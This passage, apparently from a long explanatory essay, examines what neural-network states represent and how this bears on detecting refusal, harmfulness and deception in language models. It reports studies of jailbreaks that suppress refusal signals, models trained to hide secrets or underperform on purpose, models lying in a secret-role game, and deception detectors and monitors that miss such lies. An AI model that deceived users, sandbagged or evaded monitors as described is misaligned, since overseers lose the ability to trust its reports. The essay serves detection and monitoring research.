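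Landau and Keren reply that alignment can't solve the disjunction problem. Even if two classifiers that both group dim horses with dogs were perfectly aligned, we wouldn't know whether they share a mistake or a broad concept. Landau and Keren also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that accidental correlations increase as models grow. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the reported alignment disappeared, although some local similarities remained. Landau and Keren recommend finding out what a state represents by studying which later parts of the network use it and how that use contributes to success or failure.

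A network's internal states may match something in the world only as a by-product of matching something else. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses a finding that language models' activations for colour words have roughly the same pattern of similarities as the colours themselves. But the ways people use colour words may follow that pattern too. If a model relies only on how people use the words, the match with the colours doesn't explain its success. Williams argues that a correspondence can give a system's states content only if the system exploits it.

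A network's structure narrows down what its internal states could be about. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then tried to work out from the connections alone which output neuron stood for which digit. The method was always right for networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and right 38 per cent of the time for networks trained without it. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Both kinds of network recognised digits equally well, so behaviour alone would not have revealed the difference. However, the method only had to choose among ten known digits, and a 3 differs from a 7 much more than "dog" differs from "dog or horse in poor light".

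### Three standards for the dog unit

Other philosophers have proposed conditions that researchers can check without first settling on a theory of content. Freiesleben (2023) proposes two in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network can no longer do common sums. Like Davies's condition on tacit knowledge, the second condition concerns what produces the answers as well as the answers themselves.

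The dog unit could meet both conditions, since it is active for dogs and the classifier might not recognise them without it. But it could also meet both for "dog or horse in poor light", because switching it off would also stop the classifier from mistaking dimly lit horses for dogs. Freiesleben accepts approximate representation, so occasional responses to horses don't rule out "dog", but the two conditions don't give a reason to prefer it to "dog or horse in poor light". The conditions are more useful for ruling out units with a weaker link to a concept. Freiesleben finds that units said to represent human concepts often respond to them only weakly and don't share their functional role.

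Harding sets three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use this information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She proposes a test for each. If the property is the presence of a dog, the test for information requires only a probe that can predict from the activations whether a held-out picture contains a dog.

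To test for use, the researcher changes the activations so that probes become less certain about dogs, for example by falling from 95 to 50 per cent confidence (a rise in entropy from 0.29 to 1 bit). This should happen for every plausible probe, because nobody knows how the later layers use the information. The predictions of probes for other properties, such as "outdoors", should stay roughly the same. If the classifier uses the information, its performance should then get worse in the expected way. In one of the paper's examples, a language model has to continue "the man with the children". If the researcher removes information about whether the subject is singular, the model should become less certain whether to use "is" or "are". A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that it had used that information.

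The test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake by the model. Harding imagines that the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations until probes identify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. For the dim horse, the researcher would change the activations until probes no longer detect a dog. If the classifier then outputs "horse", misrepresenting the animal as a dog explains the original mistake. On the rival interpretation, the unit already represented the horse correctly, so the mistake still needs an explanation.

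This test can therefore favour "dog", but only relative to a task. Harding leaves the researcher to specify that task. If the same unit were in a system that warns drivers about large animals on the road, responding to a horse at night would be a success, and "correcting" that response would make the system worse. Harding also accepts that two properties may be so closely correlated in the training data that it is "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent.

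Some papers leave out the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does so on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the condition as redundant as a criterion for belief. A researcher could agree with either paper and still use Harding's test to choose between two candidate contents.

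Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, doubts that networks have concepts and suggests that they instead have *functional concept proxies*. A proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in a certain set of tasks, but not in at least one task outside that set. Boge thinks that even an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", although its designers put it there, whereas neural networks develop their own.

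Boge thinks real concepts also combine with one another and can gain new connections. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat can combine its representation of that dog with its representation of a partner or of a threat. A classifier might distinguish dogs from horses without connecting dogs with legs, fur and ears, and it would then fail at a task that required those connections. Mistaking a horse for a dog in the dark would not show that the classifier has only a proxy, because people make the same mistake.

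Boge's case is strongest for networks trained on one narrow objective. He expected it to be more defensible to attribute concepts to systems with several kinds of input. Failing at some tasks also isn't enough to show that a concept is missing, since Putnam could think and talk about elms even though he couldn't tell an elm from a beech.

### Harmful requests and refused requests

Language models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both. Earlier work found a single direction that controls refusal, and researchers often assumed it represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this assumption by adding harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

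Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. At the end of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, and activations for refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these later activations might instead represent harmfulness but misrepresent it for the accepted harmful and refused harmless requests, which would explain why the model gave the wrong response to them.

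The team therefore intervened on the models' activations. They computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the mean activation at the end of harmless requests from the mean at the end of harmful ones. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. They then followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no, so that a word that normally begins an acceptance now meant the request was harmful. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

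The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the directions differ, because a direction that only promoted refusal would not have produced it. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect the model's assessment of harm. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might make it more likely regardless of that assessment. In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked what would happen without the fixed answer words. The reply was that the outputs can be mixed, and that the model may ignore the question and decline to answer.

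Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training, reduced the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares a request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless requests. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75 per cent of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

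This evidence doesn't show that the harmfulness direction represents only harmfulness. It might represent "against the developer's rules", which covers many of the same requests. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. "Harmful" may therefore be more like Wittgenstein's example of "game", a word whose uses are connected by overlapping similarities rather than one shared feature.

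### Steering one concept and moving others

An intervention is good evidence about one concept only if it leaves others largely unchanged, as Harding's test for use requires. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using about 380,000 sentences generated from a grammar and labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

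By the usual measures, the concepts looked well separated. Most autoencoder units were informative about only one of them, although each concept was typically spread over several units. The team then chose the unit that correlated most with each value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its maximum activation. Probes at the final layer measured how much this changed the log-odds of every value. The *selectivity* of a unit is:

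selectivity = size of the change in the target value / total size of the changes in all values of the other concepts

Suppose that steering the unit for past tense changes the log-odds of past tense by 3 and the log-odds of each of the nine values of voice, sentiment and domain by 0.5. The side effects add up to 4.5, so the selectivity is 3/4.5, or 0.67. A score below 1 means that the combined side effects are larger than the intended effect, even if each one is small.

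Mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the models and types of autoencoder, though the best single score was 1.29. Steering two units together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects must have come from each unit affecting several concepts, not from interactions between units.

Steering better-chosen units might have fewer side effects. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Arad and colleagues, who found almost no overlap between units that detect a concept in the input and units that control it in the output. Setting a unit to five times its maximum is also a drastic change. But Mueller and colleagues tracked only four concepts and knew the correct labels for all of them. In ordinary text, steering could change many properties that nobody is measuring. For example, Zhao and colleagues' question about harm separates harmfulness from refusal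 but would not reveal a change in the model's tone.

### When the difference matters

Engineers can often do their work without knowing exactly what a state represents. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation in which three philosophers linked to Rutgers University said that nobody had ever properly solved the disjunction problem. Image classifiers work without a solution. Landau and Keren accept that the everyday engineering sense of "representation" is useful and object only when researchers draw stronger conclusions from it. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition into parts. They think the best one depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

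If a photo app receives only pictures taken in daylight, "dog" and "dog or horse in poor light" cover the same pictures, so the app works equally well whichever one the unit represents. Once users upload pictures taken at night, the developers will need to know that horses in poor light also activate the unit. They can then retrain the classifier on such pictures without deciding whether the unit represented "dog or horse in poor light" or represented "dog" and activated by mistake.

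Whether an internal state represents harmfulness or refusal matters when developers use it to monitor a model. On ordinary requests, a monitor that reads the refusal direction will flag nearly the same requests as one that reads the harmfulness direction. When a jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal, however, the refusal monitor will miss a harmful request that the model is about to comply with, while the harmfulness monitor may still flag it. Developers who want a monitor to work against such jailbreaks need to find out beforehand which of the two it tracks.

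## What can be claimed about lying and deception

Lying and deception are harder to label than harmful requests because they depend on what the speaker believes and intends. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false. Deception is deliberately causing a false belief, with or without a lie. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The statement is false, but the model lied only if it believes the capital is another city, and it deceived the user only if it intended to mislead.

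*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) shows how falsehoods and lies differ in practice. Its detector estimates the probability that a model lied from the model's replies to a series of unrelated questions, asked after a suspect answer. When the researchers replaced truthful models' correct answers with incorrect ones, the estimated probability of lying was still low. The detector also flagged some models that had not lied yet but whose prompts made them likely to lie later. It therefore seems to detect a disposition to lie, which covers a different set of answers from "false" or "lie".

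Some philosophers doubt that AI systems have beliefs or intentions. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, therefore also considers a definition by Leonard Dung that refers to goals. On this definition, a system deceives if its behaviour causes false beliefs or lets them continue, and if it behaves this way because those beliefs serve its goals. Two models could give the same misleading answer, one because misleading users was rewarded in training and the other because it had copied a mistake from a website. Only the first might count as deceptive, and a transcript would not show the difference.

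### Stick insects, dogs and a secret agent

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the examples they need to test deception detectors, because they can rarely be confident that an answer is deceptive or honest. It criticises the test cases that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, including Chughtai, used for their probes.

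The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. It illustrates weaker kinds of deception with animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators, but the insect does nothing to bring this about. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player who bluffs acts because of what the opponent will think. We could test whether the dog is more like the poker player by seeing whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. How to classify the dog's whining therefore depends on what the dog would do in other situations, much as the meaning of Karl's words depended on what he would say about unicorns.

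One of the paper's cases comes from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents and knows about a security incident. The President asks whether everything is secure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replies that it is. MASK would label this reply dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But Gemini also describes its own posture and expression, as if it were writing a story, and a novelist who writes dialogue for a liar isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess who would write such a prompt, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. They accept that asking a model about a prompt can draw its attention to signs that the prompt is artificial, so the guess doesn't show how Gemini understood the scene when it replied.

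A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up this identity, whereas telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it drop a MASK character. If Gemini had accepted that it was Qwen, its statement "I am Qwen" was an error rather than a lie.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to measure how far playing a character changes a model's beliefs. They used false statements that a historical figure would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an ether, which Darwin's contemporaries believed. They scored each statement with a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised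 the score of these statements by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14 per cent of the time when challenged. A longer procedure, in which the model also learned from descriptions of itself written in character, raised the score by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62 per cent. Whether a role-played falsehood is a lie may therefore depend on how the model acquired the role. However, Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track a property related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. If a team testing a lie detector used these probes to decide which answers are lies, it would pass on any such confounder to the detector.

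Reasoning models offer another source of labels because they write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models but incomplete. It would label deception as honest whenever the chain of thought didn't mention it, and every positive example would contain an explicit statement of intent. A detector could then score perfectly by recognising such statements, but it would miss a model that deceives without stating its intent.

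### Four conditions for a belief

Smith and colleagues attribute beliefs using Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, under which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing it does. This often works with animals because we can guess what they want. A dog that wants food and walks to the cupboard probably believes there is food there. We are often unsure of a language model's goals as well as its beliefs. A chatbot also does little besides make statements, so there may be no other behaviour to compare them with.

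*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, looks for beliefs in the activations instead. It sets four conditions that an internal representation of truth can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, the verdicts that researchers decode from its activations are mostly true.
- *Coherence*: the verdicts fit together, so that a model that strongly believes "Paris is in France" disbelieves its negation, and rewording a sentence doesn't change the verdict.
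- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it chooses its output.

Accuracy is the easiest condition to test, but it leaves open the most rival interpretations of what a probe detects. Researchers can confidently label only well-settled facts, and on those facts "true" is coextensive with "true and easy to verify online" and with "true and believed by most Westerners". Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested truth probes that classified more than 80 per cent of simple factual statements correctly. When they added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. A coherence test exposes this failure, but it can't rule out every rival, because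 what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

The test for use is an intervention, like Harding's. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If moving the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes the model choose the newspaper, it was probably using that belief. The prediction is less obvious for lie detection, because a model whose goal is to mislead someone also needs accurate beliefs. Damaging them would make it worse at lying, but the same damage would also make an honest model worse at giving advice. The researcher therefore needs some idea of the model's goals before the test can show that it has a particular belief.

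### True answers that mislead

A perfect test for belief would identify lies but not every deception. In *Bronston v. United States*, which Berger discusses, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had an account in a Swiss bank. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. His answer was true, but it deceived the examiner by suggesting that he had never had a personal account, when he had. Anyone who uses a lie detector to catch deception assumes that lying and deception are coextensive, at least on the answers that matter.

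Berger tested this assumption on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 97 factual questions. Each question had an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer describes the prey of most African predators. Berger first told the models to choose the misleading answer. Given two worked examples, Gemma chose it for 74 of the 97 and Llama for 67. Mistral chose it for only 22, fewer than random guessing would have produced.

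Berger then trained two sets of truth probes on about 6,200 other statements and ran them on all three answers to each question. Berger trained and ran one set on bare statements, and the other on the same kind of statement given in reply to a question. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer that the probes flagged.

| Model | Format | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
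| Llama | Bare statements | 84 | 54 | 23 |
| Llama | Dialogue | 84 | 74 | 7 |
| Mistral | Bare statements | 79 | 57 | 28 |
| Mistral | Dialogue | 65 | 82 | 19 |
| Gemma | Bare statements | 84 | 47 | 18 |
| Gemma | Dialogue | 80 | 64 | 5 |

With bare statements, the probes flagged 79 to 84 per cent of the lies but only 47 to 57 per cent of the misleading truths. A probe that responded only to falsity should flag misleading truths about as often as honest answers, but these probes flagged them at least twice as often.

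Dialogue raised the probes' detection rate for misleading answers by 16 to 26 percentage points and reduced false alarms on all three models. The training data contained no misleading truths, so the probes had generalised beyond the kinds of case they were trained on. Berger suggests that they may have learned to detect deceptiveness as well as falsity. They may also have learned to detect correct answers to the question, which would exclude both false statements and irrelevant ones, such as a remark about predators in reply to a question about hippopotamuses. Testing the probes on replies that openly change the subject would help to separate these explanations, since such replies don't answer the question but needn't deceive anyone.

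In this second experiment, Berger fed all three answers through each network, so the models did not deceive anyone here either. The results show how the models process a misleading sentence that someone else chose. Their activations might be different when they choose to mislead.

A lie detector could still help catch misleading truths if someone asked further questions. If the examiner had asked Bronston whether he had ever had a *personal* account, Bronston would have had to admit it, lie or refuse to answer. Smith and colleagues suggest interrogating models in this way. It is hard to know what to ask, and *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) proposes a general question: did the model answer everything as it believes the user would expect if they had full information? The tester would supply the answer "yes" and check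 whether a detector registers it as a lie. The team says it is not yet known whether detectors can work on answers that a model didn't produce itself.

Berger would rather look for the parts of deception named in its definition. A probe could compare what the model represents as true with what it represents the listener as believing, and flag outputs that the model predicts will give the listener a false belief. This probe would cover Bronston's answer, but it would depend on two representations instead of one, and researchers would have to show that each plays the role of a belief.

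### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers test detectors on something closer to strategic deception by building *model organisms*, which are models trained to show a particular behaviour. But training a model to say that the sky is green doesn't ensure that it is lying. It might come to believe that the sky is green, or produce the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A detector's poor scores on such models might mean either that the detector failed or that the models weren't lying.

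Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 organisms from two related Qwen models and checked their beliefs. One type treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. To test whether this belief extended beyond the trained answers, the team set tasks where gender matters but nobody asks about it. For example, the French for "I went" is spelled differently when the speaker is a woman. On these tasks, organisms with a secret about gender, male or female, acted on it 60 per cent of the time when built on the older model and 78 per cent when built on the newer one. Another type deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English, and this plan appeared in its reasoning on 94 per cent of unfamiliar problems. The team also discarded any answer whose chain of thought gave no clear sign of the belief.

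They tested three detectors that don't read the chain of thought: the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues; a probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?", trained on conversations that include this question; and the unrelated-questions method from *How to Catch an AI Liar*. The table gives medians for models instructed to lie and for the trained organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it clears, so guessing gives 0.5.

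| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the trained organisms, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC is well above its balanced accuracy, because the threshold the team had set on ordinary conversations no longer divided the scores in the right place. Balanced accuracy is more relevant to someone running a detector, who has to fix a threshold in advance.

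Training explains only part of the drop. When the team instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the secret about gender, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions also did little better than guessing. These two detectors seem to fail on this kind of secret however the model comes to have it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 with the instructions, so fine-tuning is probably responsible for its drop.

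A fourth detector, a language model that reads the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained organisms. Cooney and colleagues caution that this score is partly an artefact, because they kept only answers whose chain of thought revealed the belief.

Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had set their probe's threshold. The threshold was meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe then caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive ones. But the released code calculated the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive responses caught on the role-play dataset fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The reported AUROCs are unaffected because they don't depend on a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues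 had already judged the probe's performance insufficient as a robust defence.

### Weak and strong hopes

This method of checking beliefs is circular, as Cooney and colleagues point out. To show that an organism is lying, researchers must first show what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Their test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose in at least one setting. A model whose true belief never appears in its reasoning, its translations or anything else researchers can examine would not qualify as a test case, although people most want a detector for this kind of model.

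How much this matters depends on what one hopes a detector will do. Cooney and colleagues use *weak hope* for the hope that it can serve as one of several auditing tools, which it could do even if it tracked something that merely correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The *strong hope* is that it can support confident claims about beliefs, for instance that there is at least a 95 per cent probability that a model does not believe it has a certain hidden goal. They conclude that current methods are far from the strong hope but that the weak hope remains plausible.

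FAR.AI's team gives a reason for optimism about the strong hope. A model could reflexively deny being misaligned. But to deceive only when it won't get caught, or to invent plausible excuses, it would have to keep its story consistent across many situations. The team thinks this probably requires a strong internal representation of the truth the model is hiding, which a probe could find. Smith and colleagues describe how this argument could fail. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any component that represents discovered attacks. Each one can result from a separate search through possible moves. Deception in a language model might similarly be a pattern in its behaviour that has no single internal cause.

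Even if the model represents the hidden truth, that alone would not reveal deception. The model organism that denies knowing the user's gender, for example, represents the user as a woman both when it lies and when it translates a sentence correctly. A detector would also have to determine how the model uses that belief, or compare the belief with the model's output.

### Features labelled "deception"

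Another approach is to search a sparse autoencoder for features whose text labels mention deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this with a game in which the model secretly leads one team and the other players demand to know which side it is on. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only a few times.

Four features of a Gemma model with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. The passages used to label these features may have been about betrayal without being deceptive, just as a newspaper report of a fraud can be honest. The labels could thus accurately describe features that respond to the *topic* of deception, in which case the features' inactivity is weak evidence about whether the model is deceiving anyone.

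DeLeeuw and colleagues also changed the activations of more than 100 features related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B. The model kept lying about its side, even with the features at their lowest setting. Changing a feature for bananas in the same way could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least some topics. The experiments are small and preliminary, and the game is open to Smith and colleagues' objection about role-play. Players expect one another to bluff, so it is unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should respond to such lies.

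In a second test, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. The overall pattern of autoencoder activations, without any labels, separated responses in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. They see this as a more promising signal. But a model can make the trade without lying about it, and the features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". The activations may therefore reflect whether the model traded rather than any deception.

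### Several narrow probes

If deception takes many forms, it may be better to train a probe for each. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares probes that differ mainly in the pair of instructions used to train them. The model receives the beginning of a factual statement once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive, and the probe learns to distinguish the two cases. Some of the instructions to deceive concern a single type of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. Across 2,000 probes for one Gemma model, the choice of instructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance in performance, compared with 2.5 per cent for the choice of facts.

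On ten deception datasets, a probe with general instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but someone deploying a probe can't choose this way, because it requires first seeing how the probes score on each dataset. A second test therefore used a generated dataset for each of 16 types of deception and the probe intended for that type. The intended probe beat the general probe on 12 of these datasets but was among the best three on only 8. Probes for different types often gave similar scores, so they may share a broader signal.

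The researchers believe that such probes detect an intention to deceive, because the training examples stop before the statement becomes true or false. However, the labels record only which instruction the model received. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question that was awkward for the company. The general probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies correctly classified it as honest. The general probe may have been reacting to the model's departure from its role. Von Klinski and colleagues' tests similarly suggested that some lie detectors track obedience.

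Narrow concepts can be easier to label consistently, even if their probes overlap. Two annotators who disagree about what counts as deception may still agree on whether a model hid its ability to solve a problem. But a set of narrow probes covers only the types of deception that somebody thought to include.

### Four claims about a detector

People may say several things about a detector that scores well, and each requires a different kind of definition and different evidence.

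| Claim | Definition it presupposes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The detector separates these examples. | Extensional: a labelled sample. | Good scores on held-out examples from the same collection, with controls for memorising. |
| It will detect the behaviour in use. | Extensional: all the cases that will arise in use, with some way to label them. | Error rates at the chosen threshold on such cases, including cases where the behaviour and likely confounders come apart. |
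| The model represents the concept. | Intensional, read coarsely: a verdict for every possible case, and a standard for which of the model's verdicts are mistakes. | Consistent verdicts across wordings and subjects, tests against rival concepts, and evidence that the model can misapply the concept. |
| The model acts on the concept. | Intensional, read finely: the procedure that leads from the representation to the behaviour. | Interventions that change the behaviour as predicted and leave most other things alone. |

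Under Harding's criteria, a state must play some part in the model's task to represent anything, so the claim that a model represents a concept overlaps with the claim that it acts on that concept. The second claim adds that the state causes a particular behaviour, such as a lie about insider trading.

The claim about detection in use may be enough for a monitor. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day, and 100 of them mislead customers about refunds. A monitor that catches 73 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 73 misleading answers and 999 others. About one in 15 flagged answers is misleading, but staff can find most of the misleading answers by reading 1,072 instead of 100,000. The calculation would be the same if the monitor tracked evasiveness or general misbehaviour, as long as the error rates stayed the same.

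The company can also choose a target that doesn't involve beliefs. Reviewers can compare an answer with the refund policy and judge whether it would mislead a customer, without having to determine whether the chatbot knew the policy or wanted to save the company money. They can check a random sample of answers every month, including ones the monitor did not flag, and adjust the threshold if the error rates change.

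These checks would still be necessary even if the chatbot were shown to represent deception. A probe might find the representation but have a badly placed threshold, like the one that ranked the trained organisms' lies fairly well but classified them hardly better than chance. The chatbot might also mislead customers by reflex, as the dog may mislead its owner. A detector of deceptive intent would then be correct not to flag this, but the customers would still lose their refunds.

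The monthly checks work because misleading answers about refunds are common enough to find and easy to recognise. A developer who wants to know before release whether a model is hiding a goal has neither advantage. The model may not have acted on the goal yet, and the developer may have no confirmed example of such a model to measure a detector's error rates on. Evidence about what the model represents, and how it uses those representations, could then give the developer some reason to expect the detector to work on a case nobody has been able to test.
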